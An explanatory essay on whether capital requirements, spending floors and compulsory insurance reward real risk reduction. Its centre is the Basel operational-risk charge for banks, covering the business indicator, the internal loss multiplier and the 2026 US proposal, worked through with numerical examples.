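# Whether mandated safety spending rewards actual risk reduction

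## How a requirement can change the incentive to reduce risk

Governments require many firms to prepare, at their own expense, for harm they might cause. Banks must fund part of their business with their owners' money to protect depositors from losses. In 2001 Texas began to require oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. Some writers on AI policy want developers to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety. All of these requirements cost money, but the cost does not always fall when a firm makes itself safer. When it does, the saving can make a safety measure worth buying that otherwise would not be.

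### Capital, spending and compliance

A capital requirement is the minimum amount of owners' money that a firm must use to fund itself so that it can absorb losses. The firm holds this money rather than spending it. A bank with €1,000m of assets and a €100m requirement can borrow the other €900m and lend out the full €1,000m. The requirement still costs the bank money each year, because shareholders expect a higher return on each euro than depositors and bondholders do.

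A spending floor requires a firm to spend a set amount, or a set share of some budget, on a named purpose such as safety. By the end of the year, the firm has spent the money regardless of what it bought.

A compliance duty concerns procedures. The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors agree on international standards, sets out guidelines in *Operational risk* (2026). Under these guidelines, a bank's board approves a framework for managing risk, and the bank runs three "lines of defence": business units check their own work, a separate risk department challenges them, and independent reviewers examine both. Supervisors regularly assess the arrangement.

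Those guidelines deal with operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* gives many examples, including embezzlement, hacking, money laundering, earthquakes, software failures and typing errors. (RWA are risk-weighted assets, the total from which supervisors derive a bank's required capital.) Operational risk includes fines and legal settlements but not bad strategy or a damaged reputation. For a small bank, the capital requirement for operational risk is 12% of a measure of its income and activity.

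Operational risk made up 29% of the risk-weighted assets of eleven of the largest US banks in June 2017, according to *Is Operational Risk Regulation Forward-looking and Sensitive to Current Risks?* (Migueis, 2018), a note by a Federal Reserve economist writing in his own name. Most of the losses behind that figure came from multi-billion-dollar settlements over mortgages from before the 2008 crisis.

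### Why firms take too little care on their own

A firm has little reason to count the harm it causes other people. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Banking is a well-known example. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that governments often insure deposits without charging riskier banks more, which encourages risky lending, and that one bank's failure may bring down others.

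Courts can make a firm pay for the harm it does, but only up to what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this limit affects the care a party takes. The party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)·h. A party that owns only y, less than h, can lose at most y, so if it is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)·y and takes too little care. For example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. The less a party owns, the less care it takes, and below some point it may take none.

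A party that could not pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care, and it also takes on too many dangerous activities. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage. The negligence rule can reduce the problem of too little care by excusing anyone who was careful enough from liability. A careful party then keeps all its assets, which is a stronger incentive than just lowering the odds of losing them, so some parties that could not pay for the full harm still take proper care.

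Industrial pollution offers a fairly clean test of the theory. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies a US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to make parent companies pay for cleaning up the toxic sites of insolvent subsidiaries. Courts in some regions had already protected parents this way, so plants there served as a comparison. Where the protection was new, toxic ground emissions rose by 5–9% over five years relative to the other plants, and investment in cleaner production processes fell by 15–17%. Output did not detectably change. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's liability had mattered most.

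Firms can also limit what they stand to lose by moving risky operations into subsidiaries or transferring them to other companies. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each added layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, though the correlation doesn't show that the layers came first. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), large producers transfer low-value wells to smaller and less profitable companies, and these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk. Texas spent $575 million between 1984 and March 2026 to plug 47,757 wells whose operators had gone bankrupt or had not complied, according to IEEFA, a research and advocacy institute on energy finance.

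Apart from changing incentives, regulators want money to be available to compensate victims. Shavell thinks this may be the main reason asset and insurance requirements exist. A requirement can serve that purpose even if it doesn't change a firm's behaviour and so prevents no harm.

### A model of the firm's decision

Let e be a firm's mitigation effort, meaning what it does to lower the probability or size of harm, as distinct from what it reports or spends. H(e) is the harm to expect in a year, counting everyone who suffers it, and K(e) is the capital that the firm must hold. The firm bears a share s of the harm itself, and each unit of capital costs it k a year. A little more effort then brings the firm a gain of

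−s·H′(e) − k·K′(e)

where H′ and K′ are the rates at which the harm and the requirement change with effort. If effort lowers both, the two rates are negative and the minus signs turn them into gains. The firm goes on adding effort for as long as this sum covers the cost. The gain to everyone is −H′(e). So the firm has the right incentive when its saving on the requirement, −k·K′(e), equals the part of the benefit that goes to other people, −(1−s)·H′(e).

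A control that costs €30m a year, such as software that stops fraudulent payments, is worth having if it cuts expected harm by €40m a year. But with s = 0.6, the firm gains only €24m a year from the control, so it does not buy it.

If the supervisor lowers the firm's capital requirement by €100m once the control works, then with k at 10% the firm saves another €10m a year. Its gain rises to €34m, and it buys the control. A reduction of just over €60m would have been enough, since the firm was only €6m a year short. A reduction of €160m would bring the firm's gain up to the full €40m. With any larger reduction, the firm would start to buy controls that cost more than the harm they prevent.

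If the requirement stays the same with or without the control, K′ is zero and the second term disappears. The requirement can then change the decision only by raising s above 0.75 (30 divided by 40).

### The marginal channel and the level channel

A requirement can change a firm's incentive to reduce risk by changing the marginal reward for effort, which is what the firm saves by becoming safer. The level of the requirement can also matter, because owners with more of their own money in the firm have more to lose.

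The two can differ greatly in cost. Suppose that the €40m of expected harm in the example is a 1% yearly chance of a €4bn disaster, which the control removes, and that the owners have €2.4bn in the firm. They would lose €2.4bn of the €4bn, so s = 0.6. The regulator would have to make them put in another €600m to raise s to 0.75. A relief one-tenth that size had the same effect through the marginal channel.

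Relief also weakens the level effect somewhat. If the firm pays out the released €100m to its shareholders, they have €2.3bn at stake, s falls to 0.575, and the control is worth €33m to the firm instead of €34m. That is still enough here, but it might not be with a smaller k or a more likely disaster.

A minimum asset requirement can make firms more careful by raising their owners' stake, but this depends on where the extra money comes from. In Shavell's model, people have fixed assets, so the requirement doesn't make those who meet it more careful. It only excludes the poorest, who would have been the least careful, including some whose activity was worth the risk. Shavell had earlier given the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000, where a $2 million asset requirement would exclude operators willing and able to pay for the expected harm. In Rohan Pitchford's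 1995 model, which Shavell discusses, owners respond to the requirement by putting in more capital, and the firm then takes more care. Banks seem closer to Pitchford's case, since they can issue shares or retain profits. Even so, a requirement below what the owners would have put in anyway adds nothing to their stake.

Compulsory insurance can reward each further reduction in risk, which a plain asset requirement does not. Someone with $100,000 in assets who might cause $1 million of harm saves $100 in expected losses by cutting the probability of that harm by a tenth of a percentage point. If that person must carry $500,000 of cover, and the insurer bases the premium on the care it observes, the same cut lowers the premium by $500.

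The effect of compulsory insurance on the incentive to reduce risk depends on whether the insurer can observe how much care the insured takes. If it cannot, the cover can weaken the incentive in two ways. The insurer may pay a bill that the insured would otherwise have paid, which is ordinary moral hazard. Or the premium may leave the insured with less to lose. For example, a person with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for cover, and would go bankrupt in an accident anyway, has only $170,000 left at stake. In the 1986 model, if full cover is compulsory and the insurer cannot observe care, the insured takes no care.

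Under the Texas rule of 2001, insurers set premiums by each driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), which summarises research by the economist Judson Boomhower, reports that small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably after the rule took effect, while large drillers' violations barely changed. This would be expected if large firms already had enough to lose. But many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst records left the market. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that most of the lost production went to larger firms with better records. The fall in violations therefore reflects both better practice and less drilling by operators with poor records.

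Business can also move to firms outside the rules. Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy on financial regulation, says that requiring banks to hold capital against operational risk creates a "blunt, but meaningful" incentive, but objects that the requirement is based on past risks and gives too little credit for mitigation and insurance. It adds that investment funds, which face no such requirement, have a strong incentive to take over fee-earning business that banks must hold capital against. Funds that do so also take on the operational risk of that business.

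### Duties on inputs, processes and outcomes

A spending floor sets only how much a firm must spend on safety. Suppose the firm in the example must spend €30m a year. The fraud control would bring in €24m. If another project also counts as safety spending and brings in €26m but prevents no harm, the firm earns more by choosing that project, and the regulator still sees the floor fully met.

Duties on processes specify what a firm must do. They can work without any change in s or K′, because a firm that obeys the rulebook buys the controls it includes. Shavell sees two weaknesses. The regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring, and a firm that follows the rules pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may still do too much of a dangerous activity. The firm also gains nothing extra from a useful control that the rulebook leaves out. In practice, one requirement can combine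 several types of duty. The Basel Committee expects each line of defence to have adequate budget, tools and staff, which is a duty on inputs within a duty on processes, but it sets no figure.

With a duty on outcomes, the firm pays according to the harm that occurs, as it does under liability or a charge that rises with past losses. It can then choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, including ways no regulator has thought of. But it pays only if the harm happens, someone traces it to the firm, and the firm has the money.

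### Four tests for a requirement

In 2017 and 2018, the US House of Representatives passed bills that would have required operational-risk capital to reflect a bank's current business, be forward-looking and take mitigation into account. Migueis thought these goals were reasonable but warned that interpreting them strictly would invite gaming. His analysis and the model above suggest four questions to ask about any such obligation.

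1. Does the obligation move with effort? This is K′ in the formula. If a working control leaves the requirement where it was, only the level channel remains.

2. How soon does it move? In the example the firm loses €6m a year on the control until the relief arrives and gains €4m a year afterwards. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, it will put up with a wait of five years but not of six.

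3. How easily can the firm game the measure? Suppose that €1m of clever paperwork would earn the same €100m of relief. The paperwork nets the firm €9m a year and the control nets it €4m, so a firm that can do only one of them does the paperwork. Migueis describes a milder form of this in banks, where the staff who estimate possible losses have a reason to guess low, because a high estimate raises the bank's requirement.

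4. Does it work for harms too rare to have left a record? A firm with a 1% yearly chance of disaster has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, so its record will usually look the same with the control as without it. The record can mislead after a disaster too. Banks tend to fix the cause of a very large loss quickly, Migueis observes, so the same failure is unlikely to cause the next one. Yet if supervisors let banks strike out each such loss as no longer relevant, the estimate of risk stays permanently too low, because losses from new lines of business take years to appear.

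## Requirements set by the size of the business

A supervisor can set a bank's capital requirement for operational risk as a percentage of the business the bank does, without measuring the risk itself. A bank that handles more payments, loans and trades has more that can go wrong, and its accounts already show how much it earns from them.

Basel II, the international capital standard of 2004, offered banks two ways to base their capital for operational risk on income. Under the simpler one, according to bankregblog's *Operational Risk Capital*, a bank held capital equal to 15% of its average annual gross income over three years. Under the other, it divided its activities into eight business lines and held 12%, 15% or 18% of each line's income. Gross income proved a poor measure of operational risk in the 2008 crisis. Operational losses rose while many banks' income fell, so their capital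 requirements stayed flat or fell, as the Basel Committee acknowledged when it began to revise the formula in 2014.

### Computing the charge

The 2017 standard replaced gross income with the business indicator, which is the sum of three parts, each averaged over three years. The last column gives figures for an imaginary bank.

| Part | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Net interest income, up to 2.25% of interest-earning assets, plus dividends | €5.6bn |
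| Services | The larger of fee income and fee expense, plus the larger of other operating income and other operating expense | €3.6bn |
| Financial | Net results of the trading book and of the banking book, with a loss counted as a positive amount | €0.8bn |

The bank's indicator is therefore €10bn. It must hold 12% of the first €1bn, 15% of anything between €1bn and €30bn, and 18% of anything above that. These are the same three percentages as in Basel II, but they now depend on the size of the whole bank and no longer on the business line. For the bank in the example, the charge is

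0.12 × €1bn + 0.15 × €9bn = €1.47bn

The standard calls this amount the business indicator component. To add it to the requirements for other risks, supervisors multiply it by 12.5, which gives €18.375bn of risk-weighted assets. The minimum total capital ratio is 8% of risk-weighted assets, so the capital requirement is still €1.47bn.

The percentages rise with size because the Basel Committee judged that operational risk grows faster than business volume. Two banks with indicators of €20bn each must hold €2.97bn of capital each, or €5.94bn together. If they merge, the new bank must hold €6.27bn, and the extra €330m is a mild incentive to stay smaller.

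### What lowers the charge and what does not

The bank can lower its requirement by doing less business. Suppose it gives up services that bring in €100m of fees a year. The requirement falls by €5m in the first year and by €15m once all three years in the average reflect the lower income. If capital costs 10% a year, as in the earlier example, the bank eventually saves €1.5m a year, whichever services it gives up.

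Better controls barely lower the capital requirement. The fraud control from the earlier example saves the bank €24m a year, €6m less than it costs. Under the 2017 standard, the indicator excludes the staff and technology costs of running a control but includes fines, settlements and other operational losses as part of other operating expense. If that expense is larger than the bank's other operating income, cutting losses by €24m a year lowers the indicator by €24m and the requirement by €3.6m. This saves the bank €0.36m a year on capital, far less than the €6m shortfall. If other operating income is larger, the bank saves nothing on capital.

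Bailey (2026), in *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity*, describes two payment platforms with similar income and numbers of transactions. One runs on ageing systems, with manual reconciliation and serious unresolved audit findings. The other is automated, and its operators test it regularly and fix problems on time. A charge based on income may treat the two alike. Bailey, who chairs a small standards body, accepts the business indicator as a measure of scale but points out that it was never designed to measure the condition of a bank's operations.

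The level of the charge can still make a bank more careful, but its owners have the same €1.47bn tied up whether the bank runs the first platform or the second.

### The European and British choice

For banks with a business indicator above €1bn, the 2017 standard multiplies the business indicator component by the internal loss multiplier, which depends on the bank's own past losses. National authorities may instead set the multiplier to one, as the Risk.net article *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* explains.

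The European Union has done so in rules it began to apply in January 2025, and the United Kingdom has done the same in rules due to take effect in January 2027. Under both, a bank's requirement equals its business indicator component, so the bank in the example must hold €1.47bn even if its loss record is much better or worse than its competitors'.

### The US proposal of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) proposed a similar formula for the largest and most internationally active American banks. The proposal replaces one from 2023 that had met a "significant backlash", according to the law firm Debevoise (2026).

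These banks now calculate their capital in two ways and must meet the stricter result. One uses the banks' own models, including the Advanced Measurement Approach for operational risk. The proposal would abolish that method and leave a single calculation. Operational risk-weighted assets would be 12.5 times the business indicator component, with the indicator averaged over three years. Smaller banks could opt in.

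The agencies left out the internal loss multiplier but asked for comments on whether the final rule should include it, according to *Capital Recalibration*, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen. The 2023 proposal had included the multiplier, and banks had objected that past losses did not reliably predict future ones. The agencies' own descriptions are consistent with the law firm's account. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) refers to a requirement based on "business volume". *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, a memo by Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), describes one based on a firm's income and expenses.

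The memo supports abandoning the banks' models because the new method is simpler, costs banks less to run and produces more consistent results across banks. Large banks must also meet a stress capital buffer, an extra requirement based on how much the Federal Reserve projects they would lose in a severe downturn. Aiken and colleagues argue that this buffer adds the forward-looking element that the formula lacks.

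The buffer also led to double counting, since the stress tests already project operational losses, so the Federal Reserve has proposed reducing those projections. Its staff expect the combined changes to leave the capital that banks need for operational and market risk about the same. They estimate that the new formulas would raise the largest banks' overall requirement for common equity, the strongest form of capital, by 1.4%, but that the requirement would fall by 4.8% with the changes to the stress tests and to the surcharge on systemically important banks included.

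Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, had some doubts about this part of the proposal when he voted on it. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports his "skepticism that regulators can accurately measure operational risk through a complex, standardized formula". He asked for comments on a simpler approach. A simpler formula would imply less precision, but the requirement it produced would be no more likely to fall when a bank improves its controls.

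Banks complained mostly about the 2023 version. The ABA Banking Journal (2024), published by the American Bankers Association, called the business indicator "a fairly crude proxy" and argued that the charge greatly overestimated extreme losses compared with banks' actual losses. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest US banks, objected to a $1.4 trillion increase in risk-weighted assets. It also argued that capping interest income but not fee income created a perverse incentive.

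Because of the cap, a bank that earns net interest of $4bn on $100bn of loans counts only $2.25bn of that interest. At a rate of 15%, it needs $337.5m of capital. A business that earns $4bn in fees needs $600m, even if it is no more likely to suffer fraud or lawsuits.

The agencies partly addressed this objection in 2026. Moore & Van Allen report that banks would count only 30% of their income and expenses from investment management, investment services and treasury services other than lending. The agencies had found that these activities produced lower operational losses in the past. At a rate of 15%, a bank would need $4.5m of capital for $100m of such fees, instead of $15m.

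This makes the charge more sensitive to differences between activities, but an investment manager with poor controls would get the same reduction as a careful one. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said more generally of the new capital rules that "Granular requirements are not necessarily equivalent to risk-sensitive requirements" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Open Board Meeting*, 2026). Banks also have a reason to classify more of their income under the activities with lower rates. Bailey raises a related concern about income from non-financial affiliates, and argues that the decision to exclude it should not depend on the accounting label alone.

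The agencies took comments on the proposal until 18 June 2026.

### Flat requirements and riskier business

Economists have worried since at least 1980 that a flat capital requirement might push banks towards riskier assets. In *Regulation of Bank Capital and Portfolio Risk*, published that year, Michael Koehn and Anthony Santomero model a bank that chooses among assets with different risks and returns, while the regulator demands the same share of capital against all of them. When the regulator raises that share, the bank can borrow less for each euro of its owners' money, so the owners' expected return falls. The bank may make up for this by choosing riskier assets.

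Suppose a bank borrows at 2% and can buy safe assets that return 3% on average or risky ones that return 4%. With a capital requirement of 5%, it can hold €20 of assets for each €1 of capital. Safe assets then give its owners an expected return of 20 × 3% − 19 × 2% = 22%. With a requirement of 10%, safe assets give them 10 × 3% − 9 × 2% = 12%. But if the bank switches to risky assets, their expected return rises again to 10 × 4% − 9 × 2% = 22%.

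The bank is now safer only if the risky assets are less than twice as volatile as the safe ones, because it has half as many assets per euro of capital as before. If they are exactly twice as volatile, the owners' return is as volatile as it was at the start. If they are more than twice as volatile, the higher requirement has left the bank closer to failure. Owners who dislike risk may not switch at all. In Koehn and Santomero's model, the result depends on how risk-averse the bank is, and the banks most willing to take risks respond worst.

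Jean-Charles Rochet examined a possible remedy in *Capital Requirements and the Behaviour of Commercial Banks* (1992). If a bank behaves like an investor choosing a portfolio, the regulator can remove the distortion through the marginal channel by making the capital required for each asset proportional to its systematic risk, the part that the investor cannot diversify away. Under limited liability, however, owners with little left to lose may still prefer a very risky portfolio, so the regulator may also need to set an absolute minimum of capital, which works through the level channel.

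European banks provide some evidence on how large the effect is. The leverage ratio, introduced after the 2008 crisis, requires banks to hold capital against their total assets, regardless of how risky those assets are. Michael Grill, Jan Hannes Lang and Jonathan Acosta-Smith studied a large sample of EU banks in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* (2017). They compared banks whose capital was below the new minimum with banks that already met it, before and after regulators announced the rule. The banks below the minimum took more risk, with their risk-weighted assets rising by roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points of total assets relative to the others.

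The additional capital more than made up for the extra risk. The researchers estimated that the leverage ratio would make highly leveraged banks significantly less likely to get into distress. If a bank with €100bn of assets has to raise its capital from 2% to 3% of assets, it gains €1bn to absorb losses. If its risk-weighted assets also rise by two percentage points of total assets, or €2bn, an 8% capital requirement on that increase would come to only €160m.

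The business indicator has the same weakness, although neither the theory nor this evidence is about operational risk. Suppose a bank can expand only one of two services, each bringing in €100m of fees. The safer one would earn a profit of €20m a year. The other would earn €22m but is more exposed to fraud, much of which falls on customers. Each needs €15m of capital, which costs €1.5m a year, so the bank still prefers the riskier service by €2m. If the requirement followed risk, and capital cost €0.5m a year for the safer service and €4m for the other, the bank would choose the safer one. In this case the bank would prefer the riskier service even without a capital charge, and the flat charge doesn't change that.

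A different US requirement did reward risk directly. Systemically important banks must hold extra capital, known as a surcharge, and part of it depends on their short-term borrowing from financial markets divided by their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $400bn of such borrowing and $1,000bn of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 40%. If it buys risky assets that raise the total to $1,100bn, the ratio drops to about 36%. Akos Horvath, of the Federal Reserve's staff, told the governors at the March meeting that this gave banks an incentive to hold riskier assets. The incentive was probably weak, because those assets also raise the rest of a bank's capital requirement. Even so, the staff proposed to measure the borrowing in dollars instead of as a share of risk-weighted assets.

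### When a hedge raises the charge

A formula can also charge a bank more for reducing its risk. Traders often hedge, which means they take a second position that should gain when the first one loses. In the Basel Committee's standardised approach to market risk, each position has its own charge, and the bank combines the charges using correlations that the rules prescribe. For one position with a charge of 100 and an opposite one with a charge of h, the combined charge is in simplified form

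√(100² + h² − 2ρ·100·h)

where ρ is the prescribed correlation between the two prices. The hedge lowers the total only if h is less than 200ρ.

For example, a bank owns bonds of one company and bets against the bonds of a similar company, with h equal to 100. If the two prices have an actual correlation of 0.9, the hedge reduces the bank's risk from 100 to 44.7. But if the rules set ρ at 0.35, the hedge raises the charge from 100 to 114.0. A bank that cared only about its requirement would not hedge the bonds it owns.

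The Basel Committee has already corrected a milder problem of this kind. Its 2016 standard required banks to repeat the calculation with higher and lower correlations and use the largest result. The low-correlation version cut every correlation by a quarter, so a correlation of 0.99 between two almost identical instruments became about 0.74. A full hedge, with h equal to 100, still left a charge of 71.8. In March 2018 the Committee proposed a smaller cut for high correlations, which it adopted in 2019. Under this rule, the correlation in the example falls only to 0.98, and the charge falls to 20.0.

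The correction shows that regulators can fix a bad parameter without letting each bank choose its own. But it took three years and relied on the plentiful data on correlations that traded prices provide. Severe operational losses are too rare to provide as much data, so an error in the business indicator would be harder to demonstrate.

### The case for ignoring effort

Capital is meant to absorb losses, which it can do whether or not it makes anyone more careful. For this purpose, one advantage of a requirement that ignores controls is that a supervisor cannot lower it by misjudging them. Suppose a supervisor lowers the capital requirements of ten banks by €100m each for new controls, and the controls at five of them turn out not to work. Those five banks are as risky as before but have €500m less between them to cover losses.

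A charge based on income is also hard to game. The paperwork in the earlier example would not lower it; to do that, a bank would have to give up real income or misstate its audited accounts. Because the charge uses a three-year average, a dip in one year has only a third of the effect. By contrast, the US surcharge on systemically important banks uses some year-end figures, which banks have a reason to adjust temporarily, so the Federal Reserve wants to replace them with averages.

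The charge also doesn't depend on whether a rare disaster has happened yet, so a bank can't hold less capital just because it has been lucky enough to avoid one. The formula does not detect the danger itself.

Bailey thinks regulators need much better information about controls, but even he does not want that information to change the requirement automatically. He proposes that the agencies collect standardised data, such as control test results and overdue repairs, and check whether these data predict losses. He also supports abolishing banks' own models, partly because a bank that can choose its model has a reason to choose one that gives a low requirement.

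On this view, other policies have to reward effort. Courts and regulators can fine banks for the harm they cause, and supervisors can order a bank to fix its weaknesses or require it to hold extra capital until it does. The US proposal would also still require banks to have an independent department for managing operational risk and to collect data on losses. If these policies are strong enough, it is less of a problem that the formula doesn't account for effort.

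In the United States, two of the ways to reward good controls, stress tests and supervision, may be getting weaker. A stress test rewards a control only if projected losses fall when the control works, and the Federal Reserve plans to lower its projected operational losses for every large bank. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the changes for operational risk and market shocks would reduce the largest banks' common equity requirement by 4.3%. The new formula would offset much of this reduction, but its charge for operational risk would be based on business volume. Supervisors would then have to do more to reward good controls. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the proposals, said at the Federal Reserve meeting that the Fed's supervisory staff had been cut by over 30%.

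## Requirements set by past losses

A supervisor can make a bank with a bad loss record hold more capital than another bank with the same income. Car insurers do something similar when they raise a driver's premium after an accident. Economists call this experience rating, which means basing a charge on the payer's own past losses or claims.

The 2017 standard applies experience rating to banks through the internal loss multiplier, which the European Union and Britain have switched off and the US agencies left out of their 2026 proposal. Canada applies it and Australia does not, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. (ORX is an association through which banks share data on their operational losses.)

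### How the multiplier works

A bank's requirement is its basic charge, BIC, times the multiplier, which is

ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. The multiplier is exactly 1 when LC equals BIC, and it rises as losses rise. A bank with no losses would have a multiplier of 0.54, so the most a bank can reduce its basic charge is 46%.

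The bank in the previous section has a basic charge of €1.47bn. If it loses €98m a year, LC is also €1.47bn and the multiplier is 1. Suppose better controls permanently halve its losses to €49m a year, while its basic charge stays the same.

| Years since the improvement | Average annual losses | Multiplier | Requirement | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €98.0m | 1.000 | €1,470m | – |
| 1 | €93.1m | 0.985 | €1,448m | 1.5% |
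| 5 | €73.5m | 0.921 | €1,354m | 8% |
| 10 | €49.0m | 0.830 | €1,220m | 17% |

The requirement falls slowly because each new year replaces only one of the ten in the average. If capital costs 10% a year, the final reduction of €250m saves the bank €25m a year. The bank also saves €49m a year from the avoided losses themselves. Once the full reduction takes effect, the multiplier increases the bank's financial incentive to prevent losses by about half.

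The delay weakens the incentive to buy the fraud control from the earlier examples, which costs €30m a year and saves the bank €24m a year in losses. After ten years, the lower losses reduce the requirement by €113m, which is worth €11.3m a year and more than covers the €6m annual shortfall. But the relief doesn't cover the shortfall until the bank has six years of lower losses on its record, so a manager who expects to leave in five years has no financial reason to buy the control. If the bank discounts future money at 10% a year, it doesn't recover the early shortfalls until the nineteenth year.

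Banks with the worst loss records also get the smallest reward for each euro of losses they cut. A bank of this size that loses €49m a year lowers its requirement by about €6.00 for each €1 it cuts from its average losses. The reduction is about €4.40 at €98m a year and €2.30 at €294m. The logarithm keeps the requirement from rising too steeply after a disaster by making each additional euro of losses add less to it.

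The multiplier depends on the losses a bank records, which may differ from the harm it causes. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank subtracts what its insurers have paid out, so a loss that insurance covers raises the multiplier no more than one the bank prevented. Losses that customers bear don't count either. The fraud control prevents €40m of harm a year, but customers would have borne €16m of that, and preventing their losses doesn't lower the bank's requirement. If the bank instead stopped refunding customers for another €10m of fraud a year, its requirement would eventually fall by about €45m, the same as if it had prevented that fraud.

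### Two banks with the same weakness

Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), three specialists at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, made the most direct criticism of experience rating for banks in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach for Operational Risk*. They imagine two banks of the same size and with the same losses that discover a similar weakness in their operations. One invests heavily in controls and staff and gets out of legally risky business, while the other does nothing. Under the Basel Committee's 2016 proposal, both would keep holding similar capital for many years.

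The 2017 standard changes little here. It excludes spending on upgrades from the loss record, so the repairs don't raise the first bank's requirement. But even if the repairs halve the bank's losses, its requirement is only 1.5% lower after a year.

A supervisor may not be able to correct this. Mignola and colleagues point out that in most countries the standard requirement is a minimum, whatever the supervisor concludes about the individual bank. They expect low-risk banks to lose interest in costly risk assessments that cannot lower their requirement. Their claim that the formula will reward bad practices goes too far, because the second bank continues to suffer losses, which over ten years raise its requirement above the first bank's. Still, the second bank can put off the repairs for years with little increase in its capital requirement.

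Mignola and colleagues also argued that losses counted for too little. In the 2016 proposal, the loss component (LC) was 7 times a bank's average annual losses, plus 7 times the part of that average that came from losses above €10m, plus 5 times the part from losses above €100m. It therefore ranged from 7 times the average for a bank with no losses above €10m to 19 times for a bank whose losses were all above €100m. The multiplier, ln(e − 1 + LC/BIC), applied to all but the first €110m of the basic charge (BIC).

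With that formula, doubling the loss component raised the requirement by at most 33%. If two banks had the same income and the same average losses, one would have to hold at most 1.5 times as much capital as the other, even if all its losses were huge and all the other's were small. For comparison, Mignola and colleagues simulated banks with different frequencies and sizes of loss, and calculated how much capital each would need to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. Among banks with the same average losses, the riskiest needed about 33 times as much capital as the safest.

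The figure of 33 probably exaggerates the differences between real banks. Many of the riskiest simulated banks had fewer losses than the industry's data would suggest for their size. The researchers also knew the true probabilities because they had chosen them. They acknowledge that a real bank has too little data to estimate its worst year in a thousand with any precision.

In a less extreme pair from the same simulations, both banks have a business indicator of €20bn, and the 2016 formula gives each a requirement of €4.28bn. But the worst year in a thousand would cost one bank €1.04bn and the other €3.03bn.

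In the final standard, the Committee dropped the extra weight on large losses, so every euro of loss counts 15 times. It also added the power of 0.8, which further dampens the effect of losses. Doubling a bank's losses now adds at most about 26% to its requirement. Two banks with the same income and average losses have the same requirement, whatever the size of their individual losses. For the pair above, the 2017 formula would require the riskier bank to hold about €3.8bn and the safer one about €4.2bn, because the riskier bank has lower average losses (€434m a year against €610m).

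### How far luck moves the requirement

Critics of the 2016 proposal also complained that a bank's requirement could change a great deal when its risk had not. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach for operational risk?*, simulated 1,000 years of losses for a small, a medium-sized and a large bank. Each bank had about 1,000 losses a year, 1% of which came from a process that occasionally produced enormous losses. A bank's requirement could more than double from one year to the next, even though its income and risks stayed constant.

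That test gave losses unusual weight because all three banks had a business indicator of €2bn, which is very low for the largest, whose losses averaged €769m a year. But when Peters and colleagues used an indicator of €14.7bn, chosen so that the formula matched the worst year in a thousand, the requirement still sometimes reached twice its long-run average. In a further test, the requirement reached between 1.1 and 1.4 times its average when the rare losses were relatively mild, and could reach three or four times when they were most extreme.

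The final 2017 formula is less sensitive to losses than the 2016 proposal. If the loss component of the bank in the example equals its basic charge, a single loss of about €4.7bn would have doubled its requirement under the proposal, compared with about €7.6bn under the final formula. Under the final formula, a loss of €1bn raises the requirement by 24%, or €360m. Other things equal, the requirement stays at that level for ten years and then drops back as suddenly as it rose.

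By comparison, halving the bank's ordinary losses lowers its requirement by 17% after a decade, so one unlucky year can outweigh the effect of ten years of better controls. A bank that cares only about average outcomes would still take the expected saving into account, but its board would struggle to tell from the requirement whether the controls had worked.

A regulator can't satisfy both groups of critics by changing the weight on losses. More weight strengthens the reward for preventing losses, as Mignola and colleagues wanted, but it also makes the requirement rise more after a single unlucky loss.

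### Closed businesses and late settlements

Losses can keep a bank's capital requirement high long after it has closed the business that caused them. GlobalCapital's *Operational risk capital is the worst regulation of all*, an opinion piece about the rules before 2017, argues that this encourages banks to keep bad businesses, because closing one means losing its income but keeping the capital charge. UBS began restructuring early, in 2011 and 2012, but years later operational risk still accounted for Sfr77.8bn of its Sfr223bn of risk-weighted assets.

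Old losses give a bank no reason to stay in a business, because they add the same amount to its capital requirement whether or not it closes the business. If it stays, it risks new losses that would raise the requirement further. But leaving doesn't earn the bank a lower requirement the way selling a loan does, when it no longer needs capital against that loan.

The 2017 standard lets a bank ask its supervisor to exclude losses that are no longer relevant to its risks, though the Basel Committee expects such exclusions to be rare. The bank must show that no similar legal exposure remains and that the losses are not relevant to its other activities. A loss normally has to stay on the record for a minimum period first, for example three years, but the minimum doesn't apply to losses from a business the bank has sold.

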